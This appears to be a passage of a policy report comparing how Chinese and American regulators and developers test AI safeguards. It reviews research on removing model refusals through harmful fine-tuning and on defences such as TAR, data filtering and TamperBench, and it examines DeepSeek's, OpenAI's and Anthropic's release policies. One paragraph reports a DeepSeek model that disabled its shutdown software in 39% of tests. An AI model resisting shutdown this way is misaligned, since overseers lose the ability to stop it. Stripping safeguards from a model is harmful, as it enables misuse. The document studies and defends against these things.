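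There is little sign that this interest distorted the GLM-5.2 assessment, which includes several results that favour the Chinese model. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 test makes bias less likely there. But CAISI keeps its hacking requests, biology questions and hijacking scenarios private, which prevents developers from training their models on the answers but means that a Chinese laboratory cannot check the results.

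American models also have weaknesses. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and GPT-5 from August, so DeepSeek's 94% may partly reflect the model's age.

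Money may also affect safeguards. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million above which California imposes most of its duties on frontier developers. An American company of Z.ai's size would also be exempt from most of them. A small developer in either country might spend most of its money on making its model more capable, leaving little for biology experts who can write and check refusals.

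Language could bias the results in the other direction. CAISI reports results by language for political questions but not for hacking and biology. If Chinese developers train refusals mainly on Chinese examples, tests in English would make their safeguards look weaker than they are for users in China. The same tests would still show how the model responds to English-speaking users abroad, who get the same weights.

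### A comparison that would isolate the rules

A better test would compare open-weight models from both countries, such as gpt-oss and a Chinese model of similar age and ability. Testers would run them on the same servers without filters and ask the same questions in both Chinese and English. This would remove the difference in filters and show the effect of language.

The questions should cover two subjects that developers in both countries have reason to make their models refuse. One could be hateful content about ethnic groups, which China's standard tests closely, and the other could be instructions for making pathogens, which it does not. Political questions would be less suitable, because American developers mostly want their models to answer them.

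Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Chinese models refused 95% of the hateful requests and 60% of those about pathogens, while the American models refused 90% and 85%. The gap between the two subjects would be 35 percentage points for the Chinese models and 5 for the American models. The 30-point difference between these gaps would be a rough estimate of how far the rules had shifted Chinese developers' attention towards content. A developer that was simply short of money would probably do worse on both subjects, which would change the gap much less than it changed either refusal rate.

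The estimate could still be wrong if American companies worry more about pathogens for reasons unrelated to any rule, such as the views of their staff. Testers could check this by comparing Chinese models whose developers offer a public chatbot with models from Chinese universities that don't offer one. Only the first group has to pass the standard's test, so its gap should be larger if the test is the cause.

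A change in the rules would provide stronger evidence. If TC260 added pathogens to its 31 risks, testers could compare each company's models from before and after the change, and use American models from the same months to account for general progress. If only the Chinese models suddenly refused more requests about pathogens, that would be hard to explain by anything other than the new rule.

Developers and governments already use a common benchmark for hacking ability, ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai published its own score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, alongside 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI and UK AISI also use the benchmark. How a test is run can affect the result. CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, while the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24%. The two governments would therefore need to agree on how to run a shared test as well as which questions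 to include. ExploitBench scores also measure how well a model can attack, not how well its safeguards prevent it from attacking.

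## Experiments on making models resist harmful fine-tuning

No defence that researchers have tried reliably preserves a model's refusals against a well-prepared attacker who can alter the weights. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better, at least for biology and in small models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with prompts alone and called its results a lower bound on misuse. These experiments cover the fine-tuning attacks that it left out.

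### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data, and the facts the model would have used to answer stay in its weights. EleutherAI, the research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, describes the usual safeguards as suppressing knowledge.

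Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals therefore doesn't need to teach it any virology. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that such fine-tuning often only uncovers harmful abilities the model learned in pretraining. In one experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to remove a model's refusals.

### Training against a simulated attacker

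*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to make safeguards harder to undo, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), and applies it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Unlike ordinary safety training, TAR rewards a model for still being safe after someone has attacked it.

The training has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful material for 64 steps. A *step* is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. At the outer level, the developer measures how dangerous the attacked model has become and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. The developer then discards the attacked model and repeats the process with another simulated attack. The experiments on weapons knowledge used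 750 of these rounds.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

λ · E[*T*(*A*(*θ*))] + μ · *R*(*θ*)

*A*(*θ*) is the model after attack *A* has altered its weights. *T* is a penalty that is high when the attacked model is dangerous, and E is the average over many simulated attacks. *R* is a penalty for losing useful abilities, and it rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before. λ and μ set how much each penalty counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ to 4 and μ to 1.

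The choice of *T* affected how long the model resisted the attack. When the researchers trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about each next word of hazardous text, the defence learned to hold back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps. The more obvious choice, rewarding the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, worked less well because the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

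They then tested the model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks but are meant to be harmless in themselves. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR, before attack | Score with TAR, average after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
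|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

In biology, the score climbed back to 61.3% after the attacks even with the best of four other methods, so TAR was a large improvement. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points on average, a loss that would be hard for a company to accept if its rivals did not do the same.

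TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Its protection also varied when an attack's settings differed from those in the simulations.

Other researchers have had less success with TAR. *Deep Ignorance* left it out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run, and because two earlier groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged models' unrelated abilities.

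### Longer simulations

TAR's simulated attacks are short, which may be a weakness. Simulating longer ones takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to run a new attack before every adjustment to the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER that needs less computation. The developer runs one long attack, records how far and in what direction it moved the weights, and reuses that record for many adjustments.

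The developer trains the model to give safe answers both at its current weights, *θ*, and at the shifted weights, *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the movement recorded during a simulated attack. The record eventually goes out of date, so the developer runs a new attack from the current weights. The mathematical argument for PATCHER is that simulated attacks closer in length to the real one give the developer a more accurate training signal, and that reusing the record for a limited time adds little error.

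The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on a different set, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. The protection therefore depended heavily on which set the attacker used, and a real attacker can try several.

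TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these tests, with 91.2% compliance after the first of those attacks. The comparison may overstate TAR's weakness, because it comes from the designers of a rival method and uses a much smaller model than the one TAR's designers protected.

### Scrambling and self-destruction

Other defences try to disrupt how a model processes harmful text. Circuit breaking trains the model to change its usual internal activity on harmful material while preserving it on harmless material. A related method, representation noising, makes the internal activity for harmful material look random. Both methods leave the model's other processing mostly alone, so they tend to reduce general ability less than TAR does.

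They are also easier to undo. *Deep Ignorance* reports that a circuit-broken model quickly lost its protection against answering biology questions when it was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own notes could remove the safeguard without intending to.

A third group of methods aims to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. One of them, SEAM, relies on *gradients*, the directions in which changing a model's weights improves it at a task. As Kuo and colleagues explain, SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful tasks points away from the gradient for useful ones. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient then makes the model worse at useful tasks. A similar method, self-degraded defence, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later training on harmful answers also weakens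 its general ability.

This idea is attractive because the attacker would end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but is too damaged to help with them. It would protect little if the attacker could remove the refusals without triggering the damage. Defences have often failed against attacks their designers did not account for, as Kuo and colleagues showed again in May 2026 for both TAR and SEAM.

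Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider variety of attacks might make protection more general. Most earlier defences try to preserve refusals or general safety. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) instead examines whether a released model can be kept from later learning one chosen capability while remaining useful for everything else. Such protection would be closer to what governments want for pathogens, since an attacker could otherwise teach a model what its developer left out.

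### Removing knowledge before training

*Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It used all the text for some models and first removed documents related to biological threats for others.

The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. In the stricter version, they removed every suspect document, which came to 8.42% of those in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the final stage and kept many of them, so only 4.96% were removed there. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

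Filtering lowered the models' scores on the target subject. On WMDP biology questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered one 34.7% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. Both filtered models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so filtering removed only about half of the model's advantage over chance on this test. On a harder version, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

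Filtering reduced the models' general ability only slightly, and much less than TAR did. The mildly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one, and did slightly better on three other tests. But standard tests could miss some of the damage, since a filter based on key terms also removes a good deal of harmless biology text.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien, the lead researcher, reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text eroded circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

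The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material might require even scarcer expertise. They don't know how closely the cost of such a collection is related to how well an attack would work.

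If they are right, filtering would mainly stop people who lack expert help. The well-resourced groups that can afford to fine-tune the largest open-weight models are also the most likely to be able to collect the missing documents. Filtering might therefore help most with models small enough for amateurs to run, which are also less capable.

### When the user supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about sensitive biology, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did badly without the summaries but well when the prompt included the right one.

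Adding circuit breaking helped here because it disrupted the model's processing of the biology text, even when the prompt contained the answer. A model with both protections had gaps in its knowledge and also had trouble using documents that would fill them. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

This failure matters less if one paper holds the whole answer, because a person could read it and the model would add little. The model would add more by combining several papers or explaining why an experiment had failed, but the test did not measure this because each answer was in a single summary.

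The same property could be useful on a hosted service. A company could train a model without sensitive biology and then give approved researchers a version connected to a library of the missing papers. Nobody can control who connects such a library to a downloaded model.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct its mistakes as well as fill its gaps. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the model's scores on tests of dangerous biology. One explanation is that even incorrect papers made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

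When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data instead, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot state the facts. Insulting people requires no special knowledge, and a model may have to see some abuse to learn to avoid it.

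The Chinese standard requires providers to filter "illegal and unhealthy" content out of their training data. Much of that content is opinions, insults and obscenity. Filtering it may help a model pass the test at launch, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to make the model's refusals harder to remove. Some political filtering could have a more lasting effect, where it removes facts about an event rather than a point of view. A model that had never read about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could not describe them even after someone removed its refusals, though it could learn about them from a few added documents.

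### TamperBench

Designers of defences have usually tested them with their own attacks and measures, so results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models in the same way. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from Meta's Llama family, Alibaba's Qwen family and the French company Mistral. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

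The researchers tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, to check whether safeguards survive accidental damage. Six used harmful training examples, and one interfered with the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For nearly every kind, they tried 40 settings per model, as a patient attacker might, and reported the most damaging result.

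The experiments measured harm with StrongREJECT, a test in which an AI grader scores answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer scores close to 1. The grader doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

The experiments measured the models' usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score. Without this condition, the results could be misleading. The version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful would agree to help with almost anything, but its score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would be much less use to a criminal.

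For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90, regardless of which company made them.

The defences that other researchers had already applied did little better:

- Contrastive representation learning (CRL), a development of circuit breaking, reduced the harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks, its average was 0.85, the same as with no defence.
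- TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, and the attacked model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score was only 18% even before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format. When graders allowed for that, the score rose to 24%.
- The other three defences left the model refusing about as rarely after malicious attacks as it would have with no defence.

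Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models. Four hardly changed the average harm score on the two models that already had safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, yet the attacked models still had harm scores of at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The testers may have caused some of these failures. They mostly used the settings that each defence's designers recommended, which may not suit other models, and they could not get one defence to work even with its designers' code. But an outside laboratory checking a developer's claims would face the same difficulties, and a safeguard that only its designers can get to work is not much use as a standard.

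The smallest models can look safer than they are. After malicious attacks, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for one with 8 billion. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller one gave vaguer and less convincing answers. A regulator that looked only at the total score could mistake the smaller model's lack of ability for a safeguard.

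The results match the theory's prediction that refusals would be easy to remove from released weights where the rules require tests only of hosted services, but they don't show that the rules are the cause. Chinese and American models both failed, and developers in either country had no way to make refusals durable without seriously damaging the model.

### The same model under two attack budgets

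A TamperBench experiment shows how much a result can depend on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues protected Qwen3-8B with Booster, a defence that trains a model to minimise what an attacker gains from a step of harmful fine-tuning. They adjusted Booster's settings to work well against a weak attack, then tested the model against a weak attack and a strong one.

Suppose a regulator sets a pass mark of 0.10 on StrongREJECT. The mark is invented, but the scores are real.

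| Attack budget | Without Booster | With Booster | Does the defended model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: up to 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples | 0.56 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Strong: up to 1,024 steps, with many more harmful examples | 0.81 | At least 0.82 | No |

Booster cut the harm score to an eighth of the undefended model's under the weak attack, but did not reduce it under the strong attack. A developer could truthfully report the first result and a critic the second, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge the model.

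Booster also worked less well on another model, Llama-3-8B. It reduced the weak-attack score from 0.56 to 0.41, so that model would have failed at both budgets. A pass for one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will protect another.

The two attacks differ in length and in the share of harmful examples, so the table doesn't show which difference made the defence fail. Testers would have to change one at a time to find out. They could then plot the harm score against the budget and report the smallest attack that takes a model over the pass mark.

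They would also have to agree on how to measure the budget. *Deep Ignorance* compares the largest attacks in 11 studies, including its own. Its attack ran for 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as the 500 in TAR's standard test. But it used 16 examples per step, while TAR's tests used up to 128. Its total of 160,000 examples was therefore only 2.5 times TAR's maximum of 64,000. A standard that specified the number of steps but not the number of examples per step would leave a large loophole.

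The number of attempts also matters. An attack that works with only one setting in 40 is dangerous if the attacker can try all 40, but a tester who tries only one will probably miss it. A complete attacker budget would specify at least the number and kind of examples, the computing power, the number of attempts and whether the attacker can supply documents after fine-tuning.

These differences help to explain why published claims vary. Hossain and colleagues note that designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last for several hundred. Casper and colleagues give a lower figure, dozens of steps, for the leading methods applied after pretraining.

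### From small models to frontier ones

The failures seem to carry over to larger models. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Under the same kind of attack, the larger Qwen model reached a harm score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and the larger Llama reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. The larger models had no special defence, so these results show that size alone does not protect refusals, but not how well TAR or Booster would work at that size.

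It is less clear that filtering would work as well on a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Those models were weak even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the public WMDP biology questions right, and they did not train any of the models to hold a conversation or use tools.

Filtering might work less well in a frontier model, for several reasons. A more capable model might work out a missing fact from the general biology that the filter left in. It would probably make better use of documents a user supplied, and it might learn more from each example in a fine-tuning attack. A larger training set also gives dangerous material more chances to slip through, in languages or formats that the filter handles badly. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained mostly on English web pages.

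However, attacking a frontier model costs more, because each step of fine-tuning needs far more computing power. Frontier developers can also afford to build better filters than a list of key terms. Several have said that they filter their training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Experiments on models of several sizes could show whether the protection grows or shrinks as models improve. They would be expensive, because a fair test needs two versions of each model, one filtered and one not. Training a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models takes about 31,000 chip-hours. A company is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for comparison, so testers may have to extrapolate from smaller pairs.

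Before training starts, a developer also has to decide what to filter out of the data. If officials add a subject to the list of harms a year later, the developer can't filter it out of the finished model. It would have to train a new model or fall back on the weaker methods.

### Whether filtering could work for hacking

Filtering training data suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is specialised. Few people need to know which mutations help a flu virus spread between mammals, and a model can be good at most other tasks without that information. Filtering suits hacking less well because knowledge of how a program manages memory can be used to fix a bug or exploit it, and models learn this from millions of ordinary documents about code.

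None of these experiments filtered hacking material out of the training data. TAR lowered a model's score on hacking questions from 46.4% to 28.6%, and the protection survived most attacks. But those were multiple-choice questions about facts, and the researchers used a general knowledge test, which involves no programming, to measure what other abilities the model lost. The results therefore don't show whether the model could still break into a network or do a programmer's job.

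A developer could try removing only the most specialised material, such as working exploits, malicious code and detailed accounts of past attacks. That might hinder an unskilled attacker who wants a ready-made tool. It would do less against someone who gives the model the program and a description of its flaw, as ExploitBench does, because the prompt would contain the missing facts and the remaining work would mostly be programming.

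*Deep Ignorance* attributes its success to filtering out knowledge that is precise and comes from a small number of documents. This also suggests that filtering should work poorly for a skill that a model can build from general practice. Filtering out such a skill would hamper defenders too, because they need models that can analyse malicious code.

For hacking, there is currently no model-level safeguard that a government could reasonably require of an open-weight developer. Testers can still measure how dangerous a model is, and its developer can use the result to decide whether to publish the weights.

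### What a regulator could measure now

The table sets out what testers could measure with existing methods.

| Harm | What testers can measure | Best protection so far | Largest models in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialist knowledge before and after fine-tuning | Data filtering, unless the attacker supplies documents | 6.9 billion parameters for filtering |
| Chemical weapons | The same | TAR, with a large loss of general ability | 8 billion |
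| Hacking | Specialist knowledge and practical tasks after fine-tuning | TAR for factual questions, nothing for practical skill | 8 billion |
| Harmful requests in general | How often and how helpfully the model complies after fine-tuning | Some defences against weak attacks only | 8 billion in full, 70 billion in part |

Testers could add questions about forbidden political content to the last row, though none of these experiments did. Content labels have the same weakness as refusals. Tse and colleagues warn that users can strip out any mechanism in the weights that marks output as AI-generated, so a labelling rule can't rely on such a mechanism once the weights are public.

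A regulator that required refusals to survive a strong attack would in effect ban open weights, because every model in TamperBench would fail. A regulator that tested against a weak attack could set a threshold that some models would meet. This would give users some protection from accidents and from amateurs who give up quickly, but officials should not present it as protection from a determined group. The easiest requirement to justify would be that refusals survive harmless fine-tuning, since hospitals and universities fine-tune these models in this way.

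Tests for catastrophic harms would be more informative if they measured what a model can do after testers have removed its refusals and tried to teach it the missing knowledge. If the model still gives no useful help with a pathogen, its refusals matter much less. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't add controls to open-weight models after release.

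WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons, so a model could do badly on it and still help with a practical step that the questions don't cover. A failed attack shows only that those testers did not succeed with that budget. A public laboratory could repeat the tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, using several kinds of attack, in a reasonable time, but it would need far more computing power for a model with trillions. Nobody has yet published a test showing that filtering or any other model-level safeguard withstands a serious attack at that size.

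## What developers' policies and release decisions show

Developers that publish a model's weights have no safeguard they can rely on once others have the model, so their most important decision is whether to publish at all. American companies began publishing safety policies in 2023, and DeepSeek explained in December 2026 how it will decide whether to release a model's weights. These documents show what a company says it will do and the reasons it gives. Its releases are a partial check on whether it meant what it wrote.

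### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), loss of control includes models copying or improving themselves, seeking power and resisting changes to their goals. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) had found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

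DeepSeek's staff must ask what each new model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The answer to the last question can differ between the hosted service, which has filters, and the downloadable weights, which don't. DeepSeek therefore requires separate approval for each, and ChinaTechNews points out that a model approved for the service does not automatically qualify for open release.

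For each of the four areas, staff compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. The result puts the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Only after further risk analysis, stricter protections and approval by an ethics committee |
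| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No, unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin and the committee approves |

A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its level. The best open-weight model at hacking would be at least L2 for hacking, even if it were a mediocre chatbot.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 58 is L1. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, a later DeepSeek model could score 74 and still be L1, although it would be far better at hacking than the first. A less careful rival can therefore raise the score a DeepSeek model can reach while remaining L1, without either company showing that models at the new level are safe.

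If DeepSeek withheld a model, an attacker would often use the rival's instead. But a second model may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and it gives attackers another option if the first one fails. The policy partly accounts for this. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that staff must record a model's cumulative contribution to each risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

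### What the policy asks of downloaded copies

DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish, with the filters that surround its hosted service removed. This is closer to what a downloader gets than the hosted service is. But the tests leave the model's trained refusals in place, and press accounts of the policy describe no test after fine-tuning. A model could do well because it refuses most questions about pathogens, even if a user could remove those refusals in an afternoon.

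For L2 models, DeepSeek must also prioritise protections that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. Data filtering would be the obvious choice for biology. 程 reports that the company cleans and filters its pretraining text, but does not say whether it removes any virology material.

DeepSeek also says its licence and terms of use will cover the four kinds of harm. That may require a change of licence, because it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for any purpose.

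If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The first two options are easy to carry out, but most of the defences in the fine-tuning experiments tried to remove dangerous abilities and failed to do so durably.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also says it will keep the staff who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who manage releases. Even so, only DeepSeek's own employees are guaranteed a say, and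 the company has an interest in releasing its models.

Each model card, the published description of a model, must state which risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. However, ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. Outside experts could therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin but be unable to check its size.

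### Red lines

DeepSeek takes its categories of red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is a separate document with a similar name.

A *red line* is a level of risk that the framework treats as intolerable, and a *yellow line* is an early warning below it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which the laboratory applied the first version of the framework, explains how the two lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protections and tighter control over who uses it. For a red-zone model, the developer should stop deployment, development or both.

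To place a model in a zone, evaluators consider where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and which ability would make that harm possible. For harm involving a pathogen, these might be a downloaded copy with no filters, a small group with some laboratory training, and the model's skill at working out why an experiment failed. The same ability could therefore fall in a lower zone on a hosted service that checks its customers than in an open release, which is the reasoning behind DeepSeek's separate approvals.

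The laboratory assessed seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, self-replication and *collusion*, in which several AI systems work together against people's interests. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 because models were improving quickly.

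Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, a red line doesn't move when a rival publishes a stronger model. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so a model slightly weaker than something already available doesn't need one.

### A recent DeepSeek model under the new tiers

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. The assessment found that the model's capabilities were less dangerous than those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested. If DeepSeek's staff reached the same result, the model would be L1 throughout, and they could release it without a red-line analysis.

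The same assessment also found that the model could help users find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory problems. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but downloaded copies don't have them.

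Concordia AI warns that lower ability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use. The L1 tier comes close to assuming that it does.

Concordia AI also tested the model only through an API, although the model's weights are open and it could have examined them directly. Its results therefore don't show how the model would behave after fine-tuning. Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek cites, and DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings. The unflattering results make this claim credible, but a small number of people now write the standards and run the tests.

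Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without funding from the company. Fangcun said that when the model was warned that shutdown was near, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). The rate fell to 2% when the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown. So DeepSeek had two embarrassing sets of results in the six weeks before it published its policy.

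### The American frameworks

In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier AI safety policies and the research organisation METR published a primer on them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy. Most were American, and none was from mainland China.

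The table compares the versions in force in late 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so details may have changed.

| Policy | Main harms | Example of a threshold | What the company had to do at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Add stronger protections against misuse and against theft of the weights |
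| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The same weapons as Anthropic; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control | The model gives attackers with few or moderate resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Protect the weights and review the case for safety before release |

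These thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, regardless of what other models can do. In that respect they resemble the Shanghai red lines more than DeepSeek's tiers. All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold.

A company that must keep criminals from stealing a model's weights can hardly publish them. Anthropic's policy therefore ruled out an open release of its most dangerous models, even without a separate rule about open weights. This was little burden to Anthropic, because it sells access to its models and doesn't publish their weights anyway.

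Rivals' behaviour could weaken the American protections too. In the 2025 versions of their policies, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Each company has to invoke and explain its exception, whereas DeepSeek's tiers make the same adjustment automatically.

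### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI did more than DeepSeek's policy appears to require. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled and well-funded attacker could, then measured how dangerous it had become.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. For hacking, they trained it on practice exercises in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

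The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, but the researchers concluded that it did not add substantially to what people could already do with those models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The main weakness of refusals is that attackers can remove them, and the test assumed that they would. OpenAI could also use computing power and knowledge of the model that few attackers could match. But the result applies only to the methods and data of mid-2025, and attackers can apply later training methods to the same weights.

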